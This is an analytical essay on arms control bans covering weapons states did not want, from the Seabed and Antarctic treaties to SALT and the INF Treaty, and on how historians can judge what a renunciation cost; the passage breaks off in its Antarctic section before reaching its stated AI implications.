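# Arms control bans on weapons that states did not want, and what they suggest about AI

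## Why a well-kept ban may prove little

Arms control is the practice by which states limit the weapons they build, test, place or use. *The Limits of Arm Control*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, includes under the term formal treaties, informal understandings, measures that one government takes alone, hotlines and advance notice of military exercises.

A few agreements ban a kind of weapon from a whole region. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars its parties from stationing nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction in space, but it does little to restrict other arms there, as New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* points out. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 applies a similar rule to the ocean floor more than twelve miles from the coast. Its parties may observe one another's activities at sea and may agree on inspections if reasonable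 doubts remain, according to *Seabed Treaty*, a summary by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

States have kept these treaties remarkably well. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two leading scholars of treaty compliance, wrote in the early 1990s that nobody had reported a deviation in four decades. Yet few people at the time thought the bans made states give up much. When Washington and Moscow proposed the seabed agreement, Time's *Armaments Hands Beneath the Sea* ranked it well below the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and the nonproliferation treaty of 1968. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that when the superpowers signed the space, seabed and Antarctic treaties, neither had a cost-effective plan for a major weapons system in any of those places, or a military mission that seemed to call for one.

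A government that never meant to put missiles on the seabed keeps the Seabed Treaty without effort. Its compliance is weak evidence that it would keep a ban on a weapon it wanted. Anyone who cites such treaties as a precedent for limits on artificial intelligence has to address this problem first.

### Terms

A *renunciation* is a state's commitment, by treaty or on its own, not to have, place or use a kind of weapon. The United States renounced germ weapons on its own in 1969 and seabed nuclear weapons by treaty in 1971. An *unwanted weapon* is one that a state believes adds little to what it already has. If the generals of the day thought a bomb in orbit was useful, it was a wanted weapon, even if a historian thinks it was useless.

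States often don't want a weapon because a *substitute* exists, meaning another weapon or method that does the same job and is still allowed. The Seabed Treaty, for example, did not ban missile submarines, which can threaten the same cities as missiles fixed to the ocean floor and can also move.

The *gross cost* of a renunciation is what the state gives up, before counting any gains from others' restraint or good publicity. A *costless ban* has a gross cost close to zero, but may still bring such gains. Downs and colleagues use *depth of cooperation* to mean how far an agreement makes states depart from the *counterfactual*, which is what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly.

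A deep treaty usually requires states to give up something they value, but not always. Suppose two rivals are each preparing to build a weapon that neither values, only because each fears that the other will have it first. A treaty banning it would change their behaviour a great deal but require them to give up almost nothing.

### The managerial view

For much of the twentieth century, many scholars of international relations believed that states keep treaties only while it suits them or while someone is ready to punish violations. By the early 1990s, a group of political scientists and international lawyers had become much more hopeful. Their critics called them the managerial school, and Chayes and Chayes were its best-known members.

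Their case starts from consent. International law binds states only to treaties they have accepted, and a modern treaty usually follows years of bargaining within and between governments. By the time ministers sign, the text accommodates much of what each state wants, and the talks may also have changed what officials take the national interest to be. Once the treaty is in force, ministries follow it as they follow other rules, because nobody has time to keep reassessing whether each obligation is worthwhile. Officials who dislike the treaty tend to dispute its meaning rather than break it.

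When a state does fall short, the managerial writers attribute the failure to vague wording, a lack of money or skill to carry out what the state promised, or social and economic upheavals that no government controls, rather than to bad faith. Punishment makes little sense against such failures. It is costly, it can hurt states that have complied all along, and its legitimacy is doubtful because only the great powers can impose it alone. The better remedies are clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. Openness deters even a government that is thinking of cheating, because it expects to gain less if it expects to be discovered.

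The school accepts that some states break rules wilfully, but holds that repeated demands for an explanation will remove their excuses until they must either obey the rule or openly defy it. It does not claim that counting cases can prove that states generally tend to comply. Chayes and Chayes asked how to weigh Iraq's invasions of Iran and Kuwait against its unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998), a review of the field, found the same problem throughout the research, where scholars reach opposite conclusions about the same conduct because nobody knows what the denominator of a compliance rate should be. Chayes and Chayes defend the assumption that states mean to comply on the grounds that it is useful to the people who draft and run treaties.

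### Haydn instead of Mahler

Downs and colleagues largely accept that compliance is high and formal punishment is rare, but they dispute the conclusion that enforcement therefore matters little.

They point out that states choose which treaties to make from a practically unlimited set. Governments seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect the parties to break all the time, so the treaties that exist are mostly ones that their parties found easy enough to keep. A high rate of compliance therefore doesn't show by itself whether states will keep any promise without the threat of punishment or make only the promises that need no such threat.

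The article illustrates this with a story about school music. A school board member who has backed cuts to music teaching goes to fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that has kept its funding, and counts the mistakes. Both sets of orchestras make few, although hers rehearse 75 percent less, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras with little time to rehearse may have switched to easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler or Stravinsky, to avoid embarrassing themselves. Her count means little unless she accounts for how hard the music was.

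A treaty's depth corresponds to the difficulty of a piece of music, but it is harder to measure than a score is to read. To estimate what states would have done without the treaty, an analyst can assume that they would have carried on as they were at signing, or project the trend of the preceding years. The article concedes that both estimates are crude.

### What it takes to hold a deep treaty together

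Downs and colleagues then use a simple model of trade to show why deeper treaties should need more enforcement. Two states set tariffs on each other's goods in repeated rounds. Each does better with a high tariff whatever the other does, because industries at home reward politicians who protect them. Yet both do better when both tariffs are low than when both are high. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. Without a treaty, both states charge 100 percent. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same proportion, and if one state cheats, the other drops the agreement for a number of rounds.

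Write x for the size of the cut, u(x) for what a state gains from the treaty in one round, and g(x) for the extra that it can win in one round by cheating. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that a state gives to the next round compared with this one. If the punishment begins one round after the offence and lasts n rounds, the treaty holds only when

g(x) ≤ u(x) × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

The article sets δ at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. Two rounds of punishment then weigh about 1.85 times as much as one round's benefit from the treaty. Endless punishment weighs 19 times as much, the maximum in the model. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs two rounds of punishment. The best treaty that endless punishment can support cuts tariffs by 37.19 percent.

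The ceiling exists because the temptation to cheat grows quickly as cuts deepen. The article's appendix approximates each state's interests with a quadratic formula, and some algebra on it shows that the gain from cheating rises with the square of the cut. Doubling the cut therefore quadruples the gain from cheating, while the treaty's benefit at first rises only in proportion to the cut. Whatever punishment is threatened, a deep enough cut will make cheating worthwhile.

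The figures depend on the model's settings, and 37.19 percent is an illustration, not an estimate for any real treaty. The model assumes that each state always loses when the other raises its tariff, that each has one best reply to any tariff it faces, and that these replies converge instead of escalating without limit. It also assumes that a state would keep some protection even if its partner had none. The argument also requires that each side notice a violation and that play go on long enough for punishment to hurt.

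Those last conditions are harder to meet for weapons. A state that cheats on a tariff agreement gains some extra trade, but a state with a secret arsenal might win a war, after which there may be no later round in which to punish it. Deep arms treaties are therefore harder to sustain than the trade model suggests. Shallow treaties don't have this problem, because when a forbidden weapon would give its owner no advantage, g(x) is close to zero and the treaty holds with almost no threat of punishment.

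### How well the argument fits the record

Downs and colleagues reviewed the arms agreements that the United States had made since 1945. Many of them, such as the hotline and missile-launch notification agreements, limit no weapons. Among those that do, the space, seabed and Antarctic treaties kept both superpowers on the course they were already following. (The larger US–Soviet missile treaties, SALT and START, are harder cases.) The article grants that the shallow treaties had some value as a tangible sign of a rival's intentions. It also grants that they had some unwritten enforcement, because each superpower probably knew that if it broke a treaty dramatically, the other would break it too.

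Violations are a second kind of evidence, because selection should distort them less than it distorts the list of treaties that states sign. If the managerial school is right, most violations should result from vague treaty terms or states' inability to comply. But the article finds that pressure from domestic interest groups was the most conspicuous cause of violations in the earlier world trade regime. Under eleven international fisheries commissions, the rich states that broke the rules could have paid for monitoring if they had thought it was in their interest.

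The dispute is most evenly balanced over oil tankers, an example managerial scholars often use. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the limit. The rules then changed to require separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. An inspector can see a tank far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, which supports the managerial view that openness encourages compliance. But port authorities could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Openness and the threat of penalties together seem to explain the case better than either does alone.

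Two years later, Downs (1998) ran a broader test in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*. He compared a set of multilateral environmental agreements and found a correlation of 0.74 between their depth and the extent of their enforcement. The managerial theory does not readily explain such a strong correlation. But the correlation does not prove that the penalties produced the compliance, since governments that are serious about a problem may write both strict limits and strict penalties. The agreements also covered pollution and wildlife, not weapons. Downs treats enforcement as relevant only in some settings. A rule needs no threat of punishment when no party can gain by breaking it alone, as with common procedures for bank transfers between countries.

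The two camps agree on a good deal. Chayes and Chayes also thought that treaties follow states' interests, and they took chronic non-compliance as a sign that the original bargain had not reflected those interests. Downs and colleagues grant that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined. The camps disagree about how a shallow treaty develops. The managerial school thinks a loose first agreement may lead to increasingly serious effort, while Downs and colleagues expect progress to stall where states begin to gain from cheating, unless the parties add penalties. A ban on an unwanted weapon does little to show which camp is right, because both would expect states to keep it.

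### Arms control when it is needed least

The strategist Colin Gray put a related doubt more bluntly, often saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. Taken to its extreme, this means that states can have arms control only when they do not need it. Trachtenberg (2025), a former US deputy under secretary of defense for policy who is now vice president of the National Institute for Public Policy, applies the idea to the present in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*. He observes that the United States neither wants nor needs such agreements with Britain or France. It might want them with Russia and China, but their aims clash with its own, so he expects agreements with them to prove impossible or to do US security no good.

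Some history supports Gray. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, describes how Washington and Moscow found it relatively easy to cap and then reduce their strategic arms once the Soviet Union had collapsed and the ideological rivalry had ended. The space and seabed treaties fit less well with the idea that states must be friends to reach agreement, because the superpowers concluded both in the middle of the Cold War.

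Depth, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it, explains these bans better. Even bitter enemies can agree to ban a weapon that neither of them wants. Gray's saying that arms control is possible only when it is not needed can still hold if "needed" is judged weapon by weapon instead of country by country. But a sceptic can then dismiss any successful treaty as unneeded simply because it succeeded. That criticism is convincing only with separate evidence of what governments and their militaries wanted when they signed.

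### What a free ban can be for

A ban on a weapon that states did not want may still serve a purpose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that if arms control aims to make war less likely, a theory of arms control must rest on a theory of what causes war. Maurer finds three such theories in use, each of which gives treaties a different purpose.

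People who blame war on arms industries and the militarist habits around them want disarmament, and they will support a modest treaty as a step towards it. Many of them praised the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, although it covered only land-based missiles of certain ranges and bound only two countries. By the same reasoning, even a ban on a weapon that nobody wanted can count as progress, because it helps to make giving up weapons normal.

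Others blame the weapons. Some arms reward whoever strikes first, and a state that fears losing them in a surprise attack has reason to use them early in a crisis. On this view, a treaty should promote *stability* by limiting such weapons and leaving alone those, such as missile submarines, that an enemy cannot easily destroy. Supporters tend to want fixed and lasting commitments. A ban that requires no sacrifice can serve their aims by closing off a dangerous option before anyone finds it tempting. Critics reply that weapons cannot be clearly divided into stabilising and destabilising ones.

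Those who think that certain states cause wars use arms control to seek *advantage*. They want treaties that bind the dangerous states more tightly, or that set equal limits on weapons more useful to the rival. One treaty can serve several of these purposes, and at different times. Maurer's main example is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles. Trachtenberg uses the same treaty as his leading example of American self-deception, because the largest build-up of heavy Soviet missiles came after it. Even talk of stability can hide a contest for advantage. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) interprets the 1991 START treaty as a victory for Washington's idea of stability over Moscow's.

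A government seeking an advantage over a rival can offer to give up a weapon it never meant to build, in exchange for the rival's promise not to build something the rival might have found useful. The same treaty terms may then require a large sacrifice from one signatory and none from the other, so the sacrifice has to be assessed state by state.

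## How to tell whether a renunciation cost anything

When a government gives up a valuable weapon, it usually expects something worth more in return, such as the same restraint from a rival or credit with voters and allies. If "cost" meant the loss minus those gains, nearly every treaty that a government signed freely would have a negative cost, and a ban on seabed missiles would look much like a treaty that scrapped battleships.

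The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy, with a ratio of 5:5:3 between the British, American and Japanese fleets. Those three navies each lost ships they wanted, including battleships that were scrapped, but each gained because the other two lost ships as well. A navy's gross loss counts only what it gave up, while its net loss subtracts what it gained from the other navies' losses.

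In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) also weigh a state's desire to keep a weapon against its desire to restrain its adversaries, and they add a third factor, how horrible the weapon is. They consider military value the most important factor and observe that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. But they note that governments have sometimes given up useful weapons to make war less terrible. A government may give up a lot under such a ban even if it is content with the treaty.

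### The chance that a weapon becomes useful later

A state that renounces a weapon gives up what the weapon is worth now, and also the chance that it will be worth more later. A simple formula adds the two:

gross cost = v + pV

The formula and the example that follows do not come from a published source. They are meant only to separate a weapon's present value from its possible future value when comparing treaties. The term v is what the weapon is worth to the state today beyond what its substitutes provide, minus the expense of building and running it. If the expense exceeds the benefit, the state would not have built the weapon anyway, and v is zero. The chance that the weapon becomes valuable while the ban lasts is p, and V is what it would then be worth, again beyond its substitutes. The product pV is the weapon's *option value*, the value of remaining free to build it in case it becomes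 useful.

Suppose a state is deciding whether to give up a new torpedo and an old coastal gun. The torpedo adds almost nothing today to the weapons its submarines already carry, so its v is $10 million. But there is a one in ten chance that a rival's new ships will make it worth another $5 billion during the life of the ban. The expected cost of giving it up is $10 million plus a tenth of $5 billion, or $510 million. The gun is useful today, with a v of $200 million, but has only a one in a hundred chance of becoming worth another $1 billion, so the expected cost of giving it up is $210 million. The gun ban looks twenty times as expensive as the torpedo ban on the day of signing, but its expected cost is less than half as much.

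A historian who studied the torpedo ban decades later would probably find that it cost $10 million, because there was a nine in ten chance that the rival's ships would never appear. If the ships had appeared, she would find that it cost more than $5 billion. Neither figure measures what the government gave up when it signed, because it did not yet know whether the ships would appear.

A state can protect some of the option value by keeping a *hedge*, meaning research, production capacity or a legal exit that would let it bring the weapon back. If a hedge meant the state would lose only a fifth of V while it rebuilt, pV for the torpedo would fall from $500 million to $100 million, although the state would have to pay for the hedge. A ban with an easy exit therefore costs less than a permanent ban on the same weapon. No ministry can know p or V precisely, and in reality there are more than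 two possible outcomes. But a rough guess at p is better than treating it as zero, which officials who can't estimate it may be tempted to do.

### Six tests, tried on SALT I

Neither v nor p appears in a budget, so a historian has to infer them from what governments did and said. Six tests help, and all of them apply to any renunciation, whether by treaty or not:

1. Did the state have a programme for the weapon, and how much money and how many units did it involve?
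2. What did its military and its officials say about the weapon in private?
3. Which substitutes stayed legal?
4. What did the state refuse to give up in the same talks?
5. Did it hedge, cheat or leave?
6. What did it do when the weapon's value rose?

Tests 1 to 4 bear mostly on the weapon's value at signing, and tests 5 and 6 on its option value.

SALT I is a good test case because the American record is unusually full. SALT I consisted of two US–Soviet agreements of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

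Downs and colleagues note that the United States had no land-based launchers under construction when the freeze began. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), whose heading credits it to the office of Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, acknowledged that the agreements affected no American offensive programme already under way. The only such programme was MIRV, which put several warheads on a missile and aimed each at a different target. The next American missile submarine could not be ready before 1978. The Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. The notes estimated that within five years it could have 80 to 85 modern submarines with more than 1,000 missiles, while the freeze allowed 62 submarines and 950 missiles. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing under the freeze, while the Soviet Union possibly gave up something, depending on how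 many submarines its leaders meant to build.

Money spent and units built can overstate or understate what a state gave up. The United States had almost finished one site of Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles. Yet according to the notes, Congress would not have paid for the full system under any circumstances, and tended to support a four-site version only as a bargaining chip. A state that trades away a bargaining chip gives up little, whatever it has already built. A state may also lack a programme only because the weapon is new. Interceptors to protect missile silos were still a concept in 1972, so their v was close to zero, but their pV may not have been.

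The best evidence of a weapon's worth is often a paper that its writer did not expect the public to read. *Memorandum From the Vice Director of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (Freeman, 1970) conveyed to Defense Secretary Melvin Laird a study of how one negotiating option would affect American forces, strategy and weapons. The next year, *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (Moorer, 1971) set out the chiefs' terms for a deal, which included holding the total number of missiles at its current level. The Army and Air Force chiefs objected that the Soviets could replace ageing launchers under such a cap, and wanted all launcher construction to stop. They added that if no fuller agreement followed within two years, the United States would need the freedom to develop very large missiles. In effect, they judged that a freeze would do little harm for two years but could do considerable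 harm after that.

Private papers have biases too. Service chiefs defend their budgets and have reason to call a limit dangerous if doing so wins them a new bomber. A limit may also hurt the service without hurting the state. When Japan accepted 60 percent of American capital-ship strength, Vice Admiral Kanji Kato swore that war with America had started that day. But in 1930 Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi defended a further naval treaty by arguing that refusing to compromise would set off an arms race Japan could not win, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute.

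Such disputes can stay hidden for decades. Some sixty years after the events, *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada 1993) used naval records new to historians to trace the Japanese Naval General Staff's opposition to the Navy Ministry's policy. Critics in 1972 could not consult Moorer's memorandum, which was top secret, or Kissinger's backchannel messages, which the State Department's Office of the Historian later used for its volume on SALT. Speeches are much easier to find but less reliable, because what officials say they gave up depends on the audience. Kissinger's notes were talking points for winning over Congress, so whoever drafted them had reason to play down what the United States had given up. A negotiator who wants a concession from the other side has reason to exaggerate what their own side is giving up.

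The legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, both argue that states resist limits on a weapon with uniquely valuable capabilities. A legal substitute removes that obstacle. Under the freeze on missile launchers, the United States could still put several warheads on each missile (MIRV), which would raise the number on Minuteman, its main land-based missile, from about 1,100 to about 2,100. The freeze also left out bombers, and the United States had about 450 B-52s against some 190 Soviet heavy bombers.

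But it matters whether a state was already working on the substitute or had to develop it because of the ban. If the ban forced the work, that work is part of the ban's burden. Washington was already working on MIRV before the freeze. After the naval treaty of 1922, by contrast, the US Navy had to find new ways to fight a Pacific war. In 1925 its chief, Admiral Edward Eberle, recommended longer-range submarines, more carrier aviation, large cruisers and modernised battleships. CSBA describes the same shift in every major navy, as navies competed in the types of ship that the treaty did not limit.

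What a state refuses to give up can show which weapons it values most. In the SALT talks, Moscow wanted to count American aircraft in Europe but not its own medium-range missiles that could hit Western Europe, and the agreement covered neither. The talks also failed to limit MIRV. In his notes, Kissinger blamed the Soviet counterproposals, which nobody could have verified without on-site inspections that Moscow would not accept. That may be the whole explanation, but the United States was well ahead in MIRV and had little reason to press for a limit. A refusal can reflect attachment to a weapon, a problem of verification or ordinary bargaining, and it may not be clear from the talks which. There is better evidence that a state values a weapon when it demands something in return for accepting limits. Japan accepted its lower naval ratio in 1922 only in return for a freeze on fortifications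 at Pacific bases, and it insisted on keeping the battleship Mutsu.

The American chiefs wanted insurance from the start. Moorer called for "an active program of hedges" alongside the SALT agreements, and for the agreements to lapse automatically after two years if no fuller treaty followed. According to an account published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), Laird and the chiefs insisted that the agreements were acceptable only with a vigorous research programme and new weapons, including the B-1 bomber and the next missile submarine. It also reports that the delegation formally warned that the United States would have to withdraw if the lack of a fuller agreement within five years put its supreme interests at risk. This suggests that the military thought p was well above zero. The services may also have used the treaty to win programmes they already wanted, which CSBA regards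 as a frequent result of Cold War arms control on both sides.

The last test applies when the forbidden weapon becomes more useful. American interest in missile defence grew after North Korea tested a long-range missile in 1998. President Clinton tried to amend the ABM Treaty and failed, and President George W. Bush then withdrew from it. Congress had resisted a full defence in 1972, but thirty years later the United States chose a limited one over the treaty. Officials in 1972 may still have given up little that they wanted, because the later system was meant to stop a few missiles from a small state, a need they could hardly have foreseen. But the option they gave up had some value. This test can't be applied if a weapon's value never rises.

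### SALT II, START and the INF Treaty

Whether SALT II, which the superpowers signed in 1979, required much sacrifice depends on whether one counts launchers or warheads. Downs and colleagues point out that the treaty required significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) to grow by 40 percent by 1985. Together with the cruise missiles that each bomber could carry, this left room for 50 to 70 percent more nuclear weapons. They quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who saw a "remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and the programmes that both sides had already projected. The warhead count is the better guide because warheads do the damage, and by that count the superpowers gave up very little.

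Critics of SALT I made a similar complaint about the Soviet side. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) argued that Moscow had used the agreements to legitimise a build-up it had already begun. The paper appeared during the fight over ratifying SALT II and was meant to persuade. But historians in the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office also record that new Soviet missiles within the SALT I limits became a real threat to US Minuteman missiles.

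START, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear arms, went much further. It cut the missiles and bombers it covered by about 30 percent and their warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues accept that these cuts were significant by either of their estimates of what would have happened without the treaty, even though its counting rules captured fewer warheads than the two sides actually had. But the Soviet state collapsed within months, and nobody can say how many warheads it would have kept. Downs and colleagues liken the problem to judging how much cooperation NATO required by comparing Germany's behaviour after the war with its behaviour during it. In 2002 Washington and Moscow agreed on further large cuts. By then, each had little use for many of the warheads it had thought necessary in the 1980s. START probably required less sacrifice than the arsenals of 1991 would suggest.

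The 1987 INF Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was a real sacrifice from the start, because both sides had to eliminate missiles they possessed, and the sacrifice grew as countries outside the treaty went on building their own. Eric Edelman, a senior Pentagon official in those years, recounts for CSBA that in 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, protested about the treaty to his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld. In 2007 Ivanov told Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted such missiles in its south and east to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. Gates replied that the United States would not support discarding the treaty. Moscow and Washington proposed at the United Nations to extend it to other countries, but none would join. Around 2008 Russia apparently decided to develop missiles that could fly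 at the forbidden ranges, including the 9M729.

In the formula, V rose for reasons that had little to do with the other signatory. Edelman took part on the American side, though, and Ivanov was negotiating when he promised that Russia would put no such missiles in the west. Russia also had a substitute, the Kalibr cruise missile, which would have broken the treaty only if based on land. Russia still wanted land-based missiles, which suggests either that ships were a poor replacement or that Moscow no longer valued the treaty much.

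The United States came under similar pressure. The Pentagon counted more than 1,250 Chinese ground-launched missiles in the banned ranges in 2020. When Washington left the treaty in August 2019, it mainly cited Russia's violation, but it also argued that conventional missiles in those ranges could be useful. Because the two reasons are hard to separate, the American exit is weaker evidence than the Russian missile programme that the treaty made states give up weapons they wanted.

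### The Washington treaty and its overweight ships

According to Downs and colleagues, arms control scholars regard the Washington treaty as the most ambitious arms agreement ever, and also the one with the most compliance problems. Before the treaty, the Japanese parliament had voted for eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Congress had approved the largest naval expansion in American history. The treaty halted the construction of new capital ships and strictly limited the rebuilding of old ones. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* explains that the limits on rebuilding went against the established practice of constantly updating major warships with new weapons and engines.

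Even so, the shipbuilding plans overstate how much the powers gave up. Their economies were in trouble after the First World War, and Senator William Borah was trying to cut off money for American battleships before the conference met. The United States never built up to the levels the treaty allowed, as CSBA notes. Its largest concession may have been one that a count of ships leaves out, the promise not to strengthen its Pacific island bases, which left the fleet without forward harbours for a war with Japan.

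Japan's exit is also hard to interpret. Its delegates walked out of the London naval conference in January 1936 after Britain and the United States refused to grant it parity. By then, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, fleet ratios had become a measure of status as well as safety, and political leaders had come to see spending on warships as a way to revive their economies. The walkout shows that Japan's leaders no longer accepted the limits, but it doesn't show how much of their objection was military.

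Several navies had already cheated. The Japanese cruiser Atago and the Italian cruiser Gorizia each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. The treaty let the United States convert battlecruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the Lexington and the Saratoga came out closer to 36,000, about 9 percent over the limit. Vague wording explains some of the disputes, such as what counted as a fortification, but Downs and colleagues find overwhelming evidence that the violations went beyond confusion about the terms.

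A violation shows that somebody wanted what the rule forbade. It shows that they wanted it badly only if they ran a serious risk, since even a small gain can tempt a state that expects to escape punishment. Cruiser violations were unlikely to be detected. In 1924 the British prime minister told the House of Commons that the treaty powers had no obligation to share details of new ships other than capital ships and aircraft carriers (Hansard 1924). American officials missed most of Japan's violations and responded weakly to those they suspected. An overweight cruiser is therefore good evidence that the limit had some gross cost, but poor evidence that the cost was large.

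A state that cheats by secretly building bigger cruisers avoids part of the sacrifice, while states that comply make their full sacrifice and also face a stronger rival. If a navy misleads its own ministers, the extra tonnage is evidence of what the admirals wanted, but little evidence of what the government thought it had given up.

Compliance can also be a misleading measure of how much a state gave up. In the 1920s the signatories of the Washington Naval Treaty scrapped battleships as it required, although most admirals believed the treaty had made their countries less safe. Battleships are hard to hide, and finance ministers were glad to stop paying for them. Some signatories did violate the treaty's limit on cruiser weight, so counting violations alone would wrongly suggest that this limit hurt their navies more than the loss of their battleships.

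## The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the demilitarized continent

By the 1950s, Britain, France, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Argentina and Chile had claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which reaches towards South America. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and made none of their own, but reserved the right to make them later. All nine countries, along with Belgium, Japan and South Africa, took part in Antarctic research during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. These twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it came into force in June 1961. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) counted 56 parties.

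### What the treaty says

The Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits "any measures of a military nature". It lists military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests as examples, so the ban also covers other military measures. But states may use soldiers and military equipment for research or any other peaceful purpose. The United States could hardly have signed without that exception, because American scientists in Antarctica depended on its navy for supplies.

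A separate article prohibits all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, and the dumping of radioactive waste. The treaty covers the area south of 60 degrees south latitude but preserves high-seas rights, so warships may still sail there.

The treaty left the parties' territorial disputes unresolved. A state that signs does not give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A Soviet station in the sector claimed by Australia therefore could not weaken Australia's claim or support a Soviet one.

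The treaty's original signatories, and later parties that do substantial research in Antarctica, may appoint observers, who can enter any station at any time, examine its buildings and equipment, and inspect from the air. States must also give notice of their expeditions and of any military personnel they send. The Soviet Union accepted these terms, although it refused on-site inspection in the SALT talks a decade later. It probably had little to hide in Antarctica, and it gained the right to inspect American stations.

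### What the American military thought the ice was worth

James Forrestal (1948), in *The Secretary of Defense (Forrestal) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw little strategic value in Antarctica for the time being and thought too little was known about it to predict its future value. But they warned that if the United States lost the use of the Panama Canal in a war, ships moving between its coasts would have to round Cape Horn, where an enemy established in Antarctica could threaten them. The chiefs therefore thought it imperative to keep hostile states out of any joint administration, and they opposed demilitarizing the continent.

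Government papers repeated this judgement for the next ten years. Dobransky (2014), in *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959*, quotes the 1954 policy's description of Antarctica as having "only remote strategic significance", with the caveat that new knowledge or technology might greatly increase its importance. President Eisenhower was reluctant to pay for that possibility. In January 1956 he asked what the country would get for the expense of making claims, and said that before he bought a horse he wanted to know what he would do with it besides feed it (State Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 272d Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1956). The following year he doubted that the United States would need any permanent stations after the Geophysical Year, and his defense secretary, Charles Wilson, complained about the cost (State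 Department, *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council*, 1957).

The arrival of Soviet scientists made the matter urgent. Boggs (1957), in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*, circulated a draft policy that still called Antarctica's strategic significance remote, but made excluding "our most probable enemies" an objective. The draft proposed to announce an American claim around January 1959. According to an attached paper, if the West announced joint rule over the continent, Moscow would probably respond with its own claim, and other states would find it hard to legally challenge a Soviet military base inside that claim. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, had already warned that in the end only force could keep the Soviets out.

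The State Department came to prefer an international regime with the Soviet Union inside it, where Americans could watch what it did. The armed services resisted. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) of 10 January records a complaint by Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the navy, that his service was spending heavily at McMurdo, its main base, and might be "building a house on someone else's lot", because New Zealand claimed the area. Two weeks later the chiefs told the State Department that they opposed internationalization and wanted the United States to be ready to assert claims. Burke warned that airfields could readily be converted to military use, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). An army general suggested forbidding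 only purely military uses, which is close to what the treaty eventually did.

Eisenhower settled the argument on 6 March. The minutes of the National Security Council (1958) show that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sympathised with the chiefs but thought it impracticable to exclude the Soviets. He said everyone agreed that military use was unlikely in the near future. He was thinking of the next twenty years or more, and compared Antarctica to Alaska, which nobody had thought much of when the United States bought it. When Eisenhower asked Burke about the danger of a Soviet base, Burke replied that he doubted bases there were practicable. (Dobransky writes that Burke had no response, but the minutes record this one.)

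Burke's reply weakened his own side's case, because if a base was impracticable, the Soviets were less of a threat and the United States was giving up nothing by promising not to build one. His real objection was to sharing control with Moscow. Donald Quarles, the acting defense secretary, thought the Soviets might well refuse the American terms anyway, which may have made the proposal easier for the Pentagon to tolerate.

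Denying Antarctica to the Soviet Union mattered more to the United States than using it. An American base would have done little that ships and other bases could not do, while a Soviet base could have alarmed several American allies at once. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* judged that science was a major interest of the Soviet programme, alongside military and other interests. American intelligence did not think that Soviet activity was mainly a cover for bases.

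Press coverage was more alarmist. Peter Beck, a historian of Antarctic politics, quotes a *New York Times* warning from October 1959 that the Soviets might build launching pads in Antarctica and blackmail the whole southern hemisphere. A reader who relied only on the press would have thought the superpowers were giving up a valuable military position.

### The neighbours

According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, no insurmountable conflict divided the 1959 conference. But some delegations had much more to lose than others.

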